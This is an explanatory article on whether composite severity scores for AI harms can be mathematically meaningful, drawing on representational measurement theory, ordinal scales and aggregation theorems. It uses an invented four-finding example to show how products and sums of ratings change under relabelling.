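# Can composite severity scores for AI harms be mathematically meaningful?

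## What is a composite severity score for an AI harm?

A composite severity score is a single number for how serious a harmful AI behaviour is. Somebody rates the behaviour on several scales, each with a handful of ordered levels, and a formula combines the ratings. The scales may cover how badly a person could be harmed, how many people the behaviour reaches, and how often it recurs. AI developers, outside testers, academic researchers and policy analysts produce these scores, usually because they have more problems than they can work on at once. The practice is older than AI. Engineers have long multiplied ratings to rank the ways a machine can fail, and security teams score software flaws from 0 to 10.

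A *finding* is one observed harmful AI behaviour that someone has rated. An *axis* is one aspect of the behaviour that the rater judges, such as severity. A *composite score* is a single number computed from a finding's ratings on several axes.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines an AI harm as a case in which an entity experiences harm, or potential for harm, directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Its framework distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that may occur. Incident databases mostly record harm that occurred, while laboratory tests deal almost only with harm that may occur. When a tester gets a model to give bad medical advice, no patient has followed it, so a laboratory severity rating is a judgement about what would happen if someone did.

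### What raters judge, and who they are

An AI model's answer is the simplest thing to rate. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, asked six language models 200 real patient questions and had the replies rated from 0 to 5 for the harm they could do if the patient acted on them. Written examples, called anchors, define some of the levels. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5, and suggesting an over-the-counter saline rinse is a 1.

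AI agents also cause harm through the actions they take with tools such as email and file storage. A count of successful attacks gives the same weight to saving an attacker's note in a file that only the agent can read as to giving an outsider standing access to a sensitive document. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) separates such cases with seven severity levels, L0 to L6. A completed action that affects only the user is L2 if it can be undone and L3 if it can't. An effect on another party is L4, a grant of new privileges is L5, and a chain of escalating harmful actions is L6.

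A finding can also be the failure of a safeguard, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its protections. A jailbreak's severity depends on what it would let an attacker do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes that no agreed framework for jailbreak severity exists, and has drafted one so that developers and governments can discuss these risks in consistent terms. Microsoft rates security flaws in its AI systems from Low to Critical, but sorts harmful content only into "in scope" and "out of scope". Encouragement of self-harm and insults are therefore on the same list without severity ratings.

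Experts and lay people both do some of this rating. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted wrong medical advice into five World Health Organization classes, from no harm to death. When two clinicians disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe label. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) built on the public's ratings of short stories about AI harms, then replaced the public with a model tuned to give similar ratings because they had far too many stories for people to read.

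That substitution is now common, and researchers usually check it by testing whether several AI judges agree. They often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Three AI judges reached 0.91 on Owiredu-Ashley's ladder of actions. Doshi's three judges reached 0.53 to 0.71 on kinds of risky language with clear verbal markers, such as doses, but only 0.19 and 0.31 on the two kinds that call for clinical judgement. Even high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the three judges who reached 0.91 all placed every true L6 chain at L4.

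### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, and likelihood is how probable or frequent it is. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Neither definition includes a formula.

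When the probability and size of a loss are real quantities, multiplying them gives the average loss. If one user in a hundred loses $10,000, the average loss is $100 per user. Ratings look like quantities because people write them as digits, and many schemes multiply them too. *Calculating Magnitude of Each Specific Harm/Benefit*, from the US policy group SCSP, has users score severity and likelihood on rating scales and multiply the two scores to get a "magnitude" for each harm.

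*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version that the chipmaker NVIDIA uses. Likelihood gets 1 to 4 points. Severity is the sum of two ratings, one for how long the harm lasts and one for how suddenly it starts. "Observability" is also the sum of two ratings, one for how hard the fault is to detect and one for how hard it is to predict. Each of these four ratings is a verbal category worth 0.5, 1 or 2 points. Multiplying likelihood, severity and observability gives a score between 1 and 64. The formula has no separate term for how many people are harmed or how badly.

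Simkin and colleagues say that the exact quantity of a single risk offers little insight, and that engineers need the relative levels across models and types of risk. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the scores' usefulness depend entirely on comparisons between them. The independent review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear how NVIDIA arrives at the ratings that go into the formula. NVIDIA's template for recording an analysis also shows a disinformation hazard with a score of 49, which no combination of the permitted points yields. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64.

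Schemes also differ over what "severity" includes. Barnett and colleagues rate severity and magnitude (how many people a harm affects) on separate scales from 1 to 5, then add the changes in the two ratings, weighted 0.65 and 0.35. They use plausibility only to exclude scenarios rated below 3. Owiredu-Ashley includes reach in the severity scale, so an agent's action that affects another party always ranks above one that causes the user permanent damage. Below, "severity" alone means how bad a harm is for those it affects, and "composite score" means the number a scheme's formula produces.

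### What people do with the number

The most common use is to decide which failures to fix first. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that tests models automatically and has an AI judge record each failure's severity, "blast radius" (how far the damage spreads) and reproducibility, along with the judge's confidence. A weighted sum turns these into a risk score, and cutoffs on the score set the priority. Severity ratings can also determine payments. In bug bounty programmes, companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and traditionally pay different amounts for "Critical" and "High" findings, as Barlow (2026) explains in *Beyond CVSS*, a post on the blog of a firm that runs such programmes. She argues that harmful outputs need their own severity table because the harm depends on who sees them and where.

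A score can also trigger a response once it passes a threshold. SCSP suggests that harms above a set magnitude might require regulation. Researchers use cutoffs to turn a graded rating into a yes or no. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, counts a reply as harmful if it is rated 2 or more out of 5 for severity. A threshold can be a list of outcomes instead of a number. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by outcomes that include a death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

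The third use is to compare models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has a panel of AI judges score each agent run from 0 to 5. It mainly reports the share of runs scoring 3 or above, which the benchmark treats as deliberate misconduct, and reports average severity second. The stated reason is that the share is less affected when judges use the fine steps of the scale differently. Other benchmarks compare models on a composite score. *SciHazard* (2026), for instance, multiplies the danger level of a scientific question by a figure for how usable and new the model's answer is.

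Judgements of severity now matter in disputes between governments and AI companies. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 after reports of a jailbreak. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

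### Four findings and their products

In this invented example, a team has tested a general-purpose assistant and has four findings to deal with. It rates each finding from 1 to 5 on severity, reach (how many people the behaviour affects) and recurrence (how often it comes back), then multiplies the three ratings.

| Finding | Severity | Reach | Recurrence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: encouragement of self-harm to a user at risk | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
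| B: a wrong tax deadline given to many users | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| C: wrong refund advice | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| D: a mildly insulting tone | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The order is B, C, A, D. If the team works down the list, it will correct the refund advice before it deals with the encouragement of self-harm.

Many readers will feel that C should not rank above A, although small losses across a large population, such as fines for a missed tax deadline, arguably outweigh a grave danger to a few. The products give no reason to believe that they do, because the ranking depends on how the team numbered its levels. A and C both have a 2 for recurrence, so C ranks higher because its severity times reach is 2 × 3 = 6, while A's is 5 × 1 = 5. The ranking thus depends on whether the drop from severity 5 to severity 2 matters less than the rise from reach 1 to reach 3, which the team never had to consider because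 it picked levels one axis at a time. If the team had labelled its top severity level 10 instead of 5, with every level still in the same order, A would have scored 20 and ranked above C.

The order B, C, A, D could be a fact about the four harms or just a result of the digits the team chose for its form, depending on what the digits mean. On an *ordinal scale*, numbers carry only order, like finishing places in a race, which show who came first and second but not whether the gap was a second or an hour. A severity of 4 is likewise worse than a severity of 3, but the ratings alone give no grounds for saying how much worse, or for treating the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 1 to 2.

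Most harm ratings start out this way because raters choose between descriptions. The raters in Barnett's study chose levels from "Not Severe" to "Extremely Severe", and for magnitude from "A small number of people" to "The majority of people in society". The digits 1 to 5 label those choices. A rater who picks the fourth description has not counted four units of anything, and there is no accepted unit for many harms, such as humiliation, lost trust, or a bad decision that might have happened anyway.

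When designers do tie the levels to quantities, the steps can be very unequal. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-level severity scale. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" went up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million. The study notes that the descriptions at one level may not match across types of harm, since an authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. It still reports average severity on the 1 to 5 scale. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers both average 3.49, although the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%.

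Evidence from raters supports this. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, four raters using the same scale ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4. A finer scale does not remove the difficulty. Annotators in *PluriHarms* (2026) used a scale of 0 to 100, and they still disagreed more about prompts of moderate to high harm than about the rest.

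Some researchers avoid doing arithmetic on severity labels. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the harms in real incidents from 0 to 5, and counts how many ratings fall at each level. Others avoid arithmetic only in some steps. When a reply contains several kinds of risky language, Doshi takes the highest rating instead of adding them up, arguing that severity is "ordinal, not additive". But the same paper averages ratings across its three judges and compares the six models by their mean scores, which run from 1.24 to 1.43.

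## When does a statement about ratings mean anything?

Psychologists and mathematicians developed *representational measurement theory*, a general method for deciding what numbers can show about the things they label. It starts from comparisons that people can make, such as judging one harm to be at least as bad as another, and derives which numbers those comparisons justify. The team's ratings do not justify ranking the four findings in the order B, C, A, D.

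The theory grew out of a dispute about whether anyone could measure human sensation. The British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee on the question in 1932, and its members still disagreed when they filed their final report in 1940. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that psychologists could not measure at all. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, summarize his argument in three claims: measurement needs a kind of quantity that experiments can confirm; the only known source of it is an operation that joins objects, such as laying rods end to end; and psychology has no such operation. Harm has the same problem, since nobody can combine two humiliations and check that together they equal a third.

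The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped build the loudness scale at the centre of the dispute, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that measurement means assigning numerals to things according to rules. He added that different rules produce different kinds of scale. Later theorists thought this definition too broad. They agreed with the physicists that observations must justify the numbers, but showed that joining objects is not the only kind of observation that can do so.

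### From comparisons to numbers

We start with a set of things and an observable relation between them. Here the things are the four findings, and the relation is "at least as harmful as", judged on severity alone. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a set together with such a relation an *empirical relational system*.

To support a scale, the relation must be connected and transitive. It is connected if, for any two findings, at least one is at least as harmful as the other. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as harmful as B and B is at least as harmful as C, A is also at least as harmful as C. A relation that meets both conditions is a *weak order*, which allows ties.

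Real judgements can fail either condition. A rater may see no way to compare a leak of medical records with a broken arm. Ties can also fail to carry over when "equally bad" only means "too close to call". For example, a rater may find each of ten cases about as bad as the next, yet find the tenth clearly worse than the first. A rating form hides both problems because it requires the rater to give every finding one of five levels, so the ratings form a weak order whether or not the rater's judgements do.

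Next comes a mapping, *f*, that gives each finding a number and preserves the relation:

*f*(a) ≥ *f*(b) exactly when a is at least as harmful as b.

Such a mapping is called a *homomorphism*. It may give two findings the same number, as the team did when it rated both B and C at 2 for severity.

A *representation theorem* gives the conditions under which such a mapping exists. For a finite set, a weak order is enough. Each finding's number can be the count of findings, including itself, that it is at least as harmful as. On severity, A gets 4, B and C get 3 each, and D gets 1. Infinite sets need one more condition, a countable set of reference items such that whenever one item ranks above another, some reference item lies between them or level with one of them. Luce and Narens (1981) take this result from *Foundations of Measurement*, the standard treatise, whose first volume Krantz, Luce,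 Suppes and Tversky published in 1971.

A *uniqueness theorem* then states how much the choice of numbers can vary. The recipe gave A, B, C and D the numbers 4, 3, 3, 1, while the team's form gave them 5, 2, 2, 1. Both sets preserve the order, and the raters' comparisons give no reason to prefer either. In general, any two mappings that preserve a weak order differ only by a strictly increasing function, which always gives a larger output for a larger input. The raters' comparisons therefore determine only the order of the numbers, and whoever designed the form chose everything else about them.

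Narrowing the choice of numbers further requires more kinds of comparison. The number for two rods laid end to end must equal the sum of their separate numbers, which leaves only the unit to choose. People can also compare differences. In an example from Suppes and Zinnes, a listener judges whether the difference in pitch between two sounds is no greater than the difference between two others. For harm, a rater would have to judge whether the increase in severity from the insulting tone (D) to the wrong refund advice (C) is larger or smaller than the increase from C to the encouragement of self-harm (A).

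The answers would also have to be consistent. For example, two larger steps in a row must add up to a larger step than two smaller ones. If the answers meet all such conditions, they determine the numbers except for the unit and the zero point. The team did not ask for these comparisons on its form.

### Scale types and admissible transformations

An *admissible transformation* changes a scale's numbers but keeps all the information they carry. Stevens classified scales by their admissible transformations, and Suppes and Zinnes added the absolute scale, which has none.

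| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any swap of labels that keeps different classes apart | Code numbers for types of harm |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Severity rated from 1 to 5 |
| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* above zero | Temperature in degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* above zero | Length, or money lost |
| Absolute | None | Number of users harmed |

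How someone records an aspect of a harm determines its type of scale. A count of the people affected is on an absolute scale. If the team converts that count into a reach rating from 1 to 5 without recording the cutoffs, the rating preserves only the order.

Stevens also offered a practical test for an unfamiliar scale, which is to ask how its values can be changed without defeating its purpose. If adding a constant does no damage, the scale is not a ratio scale. If squaring the values does no damage either, it is not even an interval scale. If the team replaced its severity levels with their squares, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the descriptions would stay in the same order. The ratings contain no evidence about the gaps between levels, so they cannot show that 25 exaggerates the top one.

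### Statements that survive a change of numbers

Suppes (1959) pointed out in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* that "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" is neither true nor false until someone names a unit. By contrast, the claim that the sun has at least ten times the earth's mass is true in grams, pounds or any other unit. Suppes's general rule is that a statement about measurements is *meaningful* if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales in it.

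*Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) explains that when a statement involves several scales, each may change independently. This matters for composite scores because a team can relabel the severity scale without changing the scales for reach and recurrence.

A statement can be meaningful in this sense and still be false. "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight. A statement can also be correct in the numbers at hand but meaningless, which is easier to overlook. Eighty degrees Fahrenheit is twice forty, but the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.7 and 4.4 degrees, and the first is six times the second.

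Averages of ordinal ratings fail in the same way. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, show this with two wineries that each produce five bottles, graded from very dry to sweet. Under one set of numeric labels, the first winery's bottles are 6, 6, 12, 17 and 32, and the second's are 3, 3, 3, 12 and 50. The first winery has the higher average, 14.6 against 14.2. Squaring every label keeps the grades in order but gives the second winery the higher average, 534.2 against 305.8. The first winery has the higher median under both sets of labels, because the median depends only on the order of the grades.

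Ferrante and his co-authors, who work on search engines, checked whether this matters with real data. They took seven common measures of search quality, turned each into an interval scale by replacing its values with their rank positions, and repeated standard comparisons between systems. On average, this changed about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

Stevens himself did not want to ban averages of ordinal ratings. He wrote that they are wrong to the extent that the gaps between levels are unequal, but that they often give useful results anyway. Critics of his theory have since gone much further in defending them.

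Suppes gives an example that is even closer to a composite score. A psychologist divides children's scores on an ordinal test by their ages, hoping to rank their intelligence. One child is 7 and scores 3, and another is 12 and scores 7. The older child ranks higher, with 7/12 (0.58) against 3/7 (0.43). Because the test score is only ordinal, the psychologist could replace the 3 with a 6 without changing the order of the two scores. The younger child would then rank higher, with 6/7 (0.86). The combined ranking depends on how the test scores are labeled, even though the other input, age, is on a ratio scale.

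### Relabelling the four findings

The team's products can be tested in the same way. Suppose the team keeps its five severity descriptions but numbers them 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This is an admissible transformation of an ordinal scale, and no rater has changed any judgement. Finding A, at the top level, now has a severity of 100. B and C, at the second-lowest level, have 3, and D still has 1. Reach and recurrence are unchanged.

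| Finding | Reach × recurrence | Product with severity labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Product with severity labels 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: encouragement of self-harm | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| B: wrong tax deadline | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| C: wrong refund advice | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| D: mildly insulting tone | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Encouragement of self-harm moves from third place to first. "C has a higher product than A" was true with the old labels and is false with the new ones, so it is not a meaningful statement about ordinal ratings. The relative order of B, C and D stays the same because of how their ratings combine.

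A's product is 2 times the top severity label, and C's is 6 times the second label, so A ranks above C exactly when the top label is more than three times the second. A ranks above B only when the top label is more than six times the second. With the labels 1 to 5 the top label is 2.5 times the second, and with the new labels it is 33 times. The team's priorities therefore depend on how many times worse a level 5 harm is than a level 2 harm. Nobody asked the raters for this ratio, and the team assumed it was 2.5 when it numbered the levels 1 to 5.

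Labelling the levels 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 is a choice, but so is labelling them 1 to 5, and steps that multiply are plausible for harm, as the casualty ranges in the survey by Saeri and colleagues showed. If the team has good reasons for a particular spacing, its labels are estimates of how bad each level is. Those estimates need their own evidence, and the order of the products is only as reliable as the estimates.

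The order of the products would be meaningless even if the levels were known to be equally spaced, because adding a constant to every label is admissible on an interval scale too. If the team numbered the levels 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, each step would still be one point, but the products would be 28 for A, 132 for B, 66 for C and 60 for D. A, the encouragement of self-harm, would then rank last. It came second when the top label was 10 and the other levels were unchanged, and it has now held every position from first to last without any change in what the raters said about it.

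The team can still compute its products, and "A scores 10 on this form" is true because anyone who uses the same form and ratings will get 10. Adams, Fagot and Robinson (1965) argued that a statistic is appropriate or inappropriate only relative to the statements made about it. The team can correctly report that A scores lower than C on its form, but the ratings do not support the claim that A is less serious than C. Repeating the calculation cannot help, because every repetition relies on the same unsupported assumption about ratios. Luce and Suppes warn users of numerical scales "not to go beyond the information actually coded numerically", and multiplying the team's ratings does go beyond it.

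The result shows only that sorting findings into ordered levels does not produce a stronger scale, so it may still be possible to measure severity on one in some other way. Roberts and colleagues add that a meaningful number can still be useless for the decision at hand, or illegitimate because of how people collected it. They also report that the psychologist Joel Michell objects to the word "meaningless" because it encourages people to ignore statements that sometimes deserve attention. For example, a product of ratings that puts a self-harm case below a refund error is a good reason to look at the form again.

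The mathematics is less controversial than the conclusions people draw from it. *Measured Inference*, a philosophical study of the subject, separates the theorems from the broader claims about knowledge that often accompany them. Critics mostly dispute those claims, especially the idea that a scale's type forbids certain statistics.

### Proposals for AI evaluation

Several recent papers apply this theory to AI testing. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) makes the most direct proposal: anyone who makes a measurement claim about an AI system would have to declare the objects being compared, the numbers used, the mapping from objects to numbers, and the transformations that preserve the information. For the team's severity axis, the last item would be "any strictly increasing function", so readers would know immediately that the ratings cannot be meaningfully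 multiplied.

Perrier also warns that some orderings may not exist. One model can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others, in which case "at least as capable as" does not rank the two, and no single scale can represent it. The paper outlines a research programme and reports no measurements, so whether evaluators could fill in such declarations in practice is an open question.

Other work uses measurement theory more loosely. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses it to examine existing benchmarks, including whether a difference between two scores can be interpreted the same way across models and over time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses red teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave. It describes a spectrum from representational measurement, as in physics, to pragmatic measurement, in which the procedure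 partly defines the thing it measures. Harm ratings lie towards the pragmatic end, since the written descriptions on a rating form partly define what counts as severe. Designers therefore have some freedom in defining severity, but an ordered list of descriptions still doesn't establish ratios between the levels.

More modestly, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends that any evaluation that aggregates scores from AI judges report order and level separately. For order, evaluators would report how often the judge ranks items correctly, accounting for ties. For level, they would report whether the judge scores too high or too low, how widely it spreads its scores, and how many items cross each of several thresholds.

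*Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of hate speech ratings, built one measurement scale from AI models' ratings and another from people's ratings. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but they placed some of the questions that raters had answered about the comments at different positions.

Both scales in that study come from a family of statistical models named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. These models estimate the gaps between levels instead of assuming that they are equal. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a version for benchmarks in which judges score AI models' answers. It treats each score as an ordered category. The log of the odds that an answer gets score *k* rather than *k* − 1 is

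θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the ability of the AI model, δ the difficulty of the item, α the strictness of the judge, and τₖ the threshold between the two scores. The thresholds can be any distance apart, and the data determine where they fall. According to the paper, leaderboards that treat ordinal scores as interval data systematically show some effects in the wrong direction, and more data does not correct the error.

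If a model of this kind fits the judgements, it could supply some of the information about harm that a five-level rating form leaves out. Perrier classes scores from such models as interval scales with an arbitrary zero. A team could then compare average severities, but it still couldn't meaningfully multiply severity by reach, because moving the zero can change which finding comes first.

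## Which ways of combining ratings survive relabelling?

Instead of multiplying the ratings, the team could add them, take the worst one, or compare findings on severity first and use the other axes to break ties. We can check each of these rules with the relabelling test that the product failed.

The test has a harder and an easier version. In the harder one, the team relabels each axis separately, which is fair if a 4 for severity can't be compared with a 4 for reach. In the easier one, the team gives every axis the same new labels. That is enough only if the axes are *commensurate*, meaning that a 4 on one axis is as bad as a 4 on another.

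### Eight rules, four findings

The team rated A (encouragement of self-harm) 5 for severity, 1 for reach and 2 for recurrence. In the same order, B (the wrong tax deadline) got 2, 4, 3; C (the wrong refund advice) got 2, 3, 2; and D (the insulting tone) got 1, 3, 2.

The sums are 8 for A, 9 for B, 7 for C and 6 for D. A weighted sum in which severity and reach count double gives 14, 15, 12 and 10. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, so it always ranks findings in the same order as the product. The maximum is a finding's worst rating (5, 4, 3 and 3), and the median is its middle one (2, 3, 2 and 2). *Lexicographic order* ranks findings by severity, then breaks ties by reach and any remaining ties by recurrence. One finding *dominates* another if it is at least as bad on every axis and worse on at least one.

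The table shows how each rule ranks the findings, worst first, with the original labels (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and with the new ones (1, 3, 10, 30, 100). An equals sign marks a tie.

| Rule | Labels 1 to 5 | New labels for severity only | New labels for reach only | New labels for all three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product or geometric mean | B, C, A, D | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, A | B, A, C, D |
| Sum | B, A, C, D | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, A | A, B, C, D |
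| Weighted sum | B, A, C, D | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, A | A, B, C, D |
| Maximum | A, B, C = D | A, B, C = D | B, C = D, A | A, B, C = D |
| Median | B, A = C = D | B = C, A = D | B, A = C = D | B, A = C = D |
| Lexicographic order | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Dominance | B, C, D; A unranked | B, C, D; A unranked | B, C, D; A unranked | B, C, D; A unranked |

Products and sums fail the test both when one axis is relabelled alone and when all three are relabelled together. Weights don't help, because doubling an axis's weight has the same effect on a sum as doubling all its labels. The maximum and the median fail only when one axis is relabelled alone, and lexicographic order and dominance pass in both cases.

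One set of new labels can show that a rule fails, but it can't show that a rule always holds. That takes a proof.

### When each axis has its own labels

Dominance survives relabelling. B is as severe as C and worse on reach and recurrence, and new labels that keep each axis in order can't alter any of those three comparisons. But dominance can't rank A, the finding the team most wanted to place. A has the highest severity and the lowest reach, so it neither dominates any other finding nor is dominated by one. Methods such as Hasse diagrams and average ranks help display and analyse such partial orders, but none of them creates a comparison that the ratings lack.

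Dominance also explains why B, C and D kept their order in the team's products however the team relabelled the ratings. If one finding is worse on one axis and a second finding is worse on the other, stretching the labels far enough on the first axis puts the first finding ahead on the sum or the product, and stretching them far enough on the other axis puts the second finding ahead. So a sum or a product ranks one finding above another under every labelling only when the first finding dominates the second. Any other ranking the team's products give, including A's third place, depends on the labels.

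Perhaps a cleverer formula could do better. Kim (1990), in *On the possible scientific laws*, derived the formulas that different combinations of scale types allow, and one of the results closes off nearly all of them for ordinal ratings. Marichal and Mathonet (1999), in *On Comparison Meaningfulness of Aggregation Functions*, state it as follows. Suppose that a function *M* turns *n* ratings into a score, and that

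- *M* is continuous, so a tiny change in the ratings never makes the score jump;
- relabelling each axis separately, in any order-preserving way, never changes which of two findings has the higher score, and never makes or breaks a tie.

Then either *M* gives every finding the same score, or there is a single axis *k* with

*M*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *g*(*x*ₖ),

where *g* is continuous and either always rises or always falls. The score depends on one axis, and the other ratings have no effect on it.

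The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two axes, severity and reach. Suppose the score rises with both. Because the score is continuous, some severe harm to few people must score exactly the same as some milder harm to more people. Now relabel severity so that the higher of these two severity labels goes up a little and the lower one stays the same. If the rule survives relabelling, the two scores must still be equal. The milder harm's labels haven't changed, so its score hasn't either. The severe harm's score must therefore also be unchanged, even though its severity label went up, which contradicts the assumption that the score rises with severity. So a rule that survives separate relabelling of two ordinal axes can't trade one off against the other.

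Lexicographic order survives relabelling because it allows no trade-offs, so no amount of reach makes up for one level of severity. However, it isn't really a score. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, report that the one-axis result holds even for discontinuous functions, provided the scales have no top or bottom level. Lexicographic order uses all the axes and survives relabelling, so no numerical formula can reproduce it on such scales. On a five-level form, the team could read each finding's ratings in a row as a single number, 512 for A and 243 for B, but this only works while every label is a single digit.

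The lack of trade-offs is also a practical problem. Ranking by severity first would put bad refund advice that reached one customer once above an insulting tone that reached every customer daily. Some teams would accept that only for the top severity level.

Kim's theorem has the same form as a result in voting theory. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, any rule for merging voters' rankings that meets a few mild conditions has a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always prevail. In Kim's theorem, the axes are the voters and the findings are the candidates. Marichal and Mathonet introduce the theorem with a table of voters and candidates, and conclude that such a procedure has a dictator. Lexicographic order also has one in Arrow's sense, since severity prevails whenever two findings differ on it. A dictator is less objectionable here than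 in an election, because ignoring a recurrence rating wrongs nobody, but a team that wants one axis to decide every comparison has little reason to rate the others.

### When the axes share one scale

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if we measure each person's welfare more finely but can't compare one person's welfare with another's. We can avoid the result by allowing such comparisons. For instance, if we can say that one person is worse off than another, we can judge a society by the welfare of its worst-off member.

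Commensurate axes do the same for harm ratings. If a 4 means the same on every axis, new labels must apply to all axes at once, so fewer relabellings can upset a rule. Marichal and Mathonet work out which rules then survive, again requiring continuity and also requiring that a finding with the same rating on every axis get that rating as its score. The surviving rules are exactly those built from the ratings using only "take the larger" and "take the smaller". If the rule must also treat all axes alike, it has to sort the ratings from lowest to highest and pick the one at a fixed position. For three axes, this leaves the minimum, the median and the maximum.

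A's average rating shows why no other rule survives relabelling. The average of 5, 1 and 2 is about 2.67, so A ties with an imaginary finding rated 2.67 on every axis. Suppose new labels leave 1, 2 and 5 unchanged but move 2.67 up to 3. A's average is still 2.67, but the imaginary finding now scores 3, which breaks the tie. The same problem affects any rule whose score falls between the ratings, so a rule that survives must return one of the ratings themselves. Continuity then prevents the score from jumping when the rule switches from one axis's rating to another's.

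A rule can also treat the axes differently. A team could take the smaller of reach and recurrence, then the larger of that and severity, so that a harm counts as serious if it is either severe or both widespread and persistent. This gives A a 5, B a 3, and C and D a 2 each. With three axes, there are 18 rules built from minimums and maximums. With two, there are only four: either axis alone, the minimum and the maximum.

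If continuity isn't required, some odd rules survive any relabelling. Marichal and Mesiar give the example of the mode, the most frequent rating, with ties going to the lowest. It can fall when a harm gets worse. Ratings of 1, 3 and 3 have a mode of 3, but raising one of the 3s to a 4 makes a three-way tie, so the mode falls to 1.

Making the axes commensurate is the hard part. The US Air Quality Index, one of the cases that Roberts and colleagues examine, rates five pollutants separately and reports the highest rating. Ratings from 51 to 100 correspond to 0.055 to 0.070 parts per million of ozone and 4.5 to 9.4 parts per million of carbon monoxide. The Environmental Protection Agency matched these ranges by their effects on health, so a 90 for one gas is meant to be as bad as a 90 for the other. The team never matched its axes in this way. Nothing on its form indicates that a reach of 4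 is worse than a severity of 3, yet the maximum relies on such comparisons when it ranks B above a finding rated 3 for severity and 1 for everything else.

Even with commensurate axes, the maximum ignores every value except the highest. A day with one pollutant at 301 and four at 25 is "Hazardous", while a day with all five at 300 is only "Very Unhealthy". Roberts and colleagues argue that ranking the first day as worse may be meaningful but is useless for a decision. Averaging the five numbers would rank the days more sensibly. They accept such an average here because published concentrations fix the numbers, but reject it as meaningless for pollutants rated from 1 to 5.

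In the team's case, the maximum ties C with D because both have a 3 for reach, even though C dominates D. A simple fix is to compare the worst ratings first, then the second worst, then the third. C's ratings in that order are 3, 2, 2 and D's are 3, 2, 1, so C ranks as more severe. This method survives any relabelling that all axes share. It is not a continuous score, for the same reason that lexicographic order isn't.

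These theorems all concern formulas that must work for any labels and any number of levels. A team with one fixed form doesn't need a formula that general. It can list a priority for every combination of descriptions, and relabelling won't affect this table because it involves no arithmetic. Marichal and Mesiar note that there are far more possible tables than scale-independent rules. With two axes of five levels each, 5²⁵ tables (about 300 quadrillion) return one of the five levels, but only the four rules above work independently of the scale. The theorems don't determine which table to use, so the team has to judge each entry.

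### Yes-or-no factors

Multiplying ordinal ratings by 1 or 0 is harmless. Suppose a second tester tries to reproduce each finding, and the team multiplies severity by 1 if the attempt succeeds and by 0 if it fails. If only B fails, the scores are 5 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. With the severity labels 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, the scores become 100, 0, 3 and 1, and the order is the same. The factor only determines whether a finding counts, so this works under any severity labels as long as they are all above zero.

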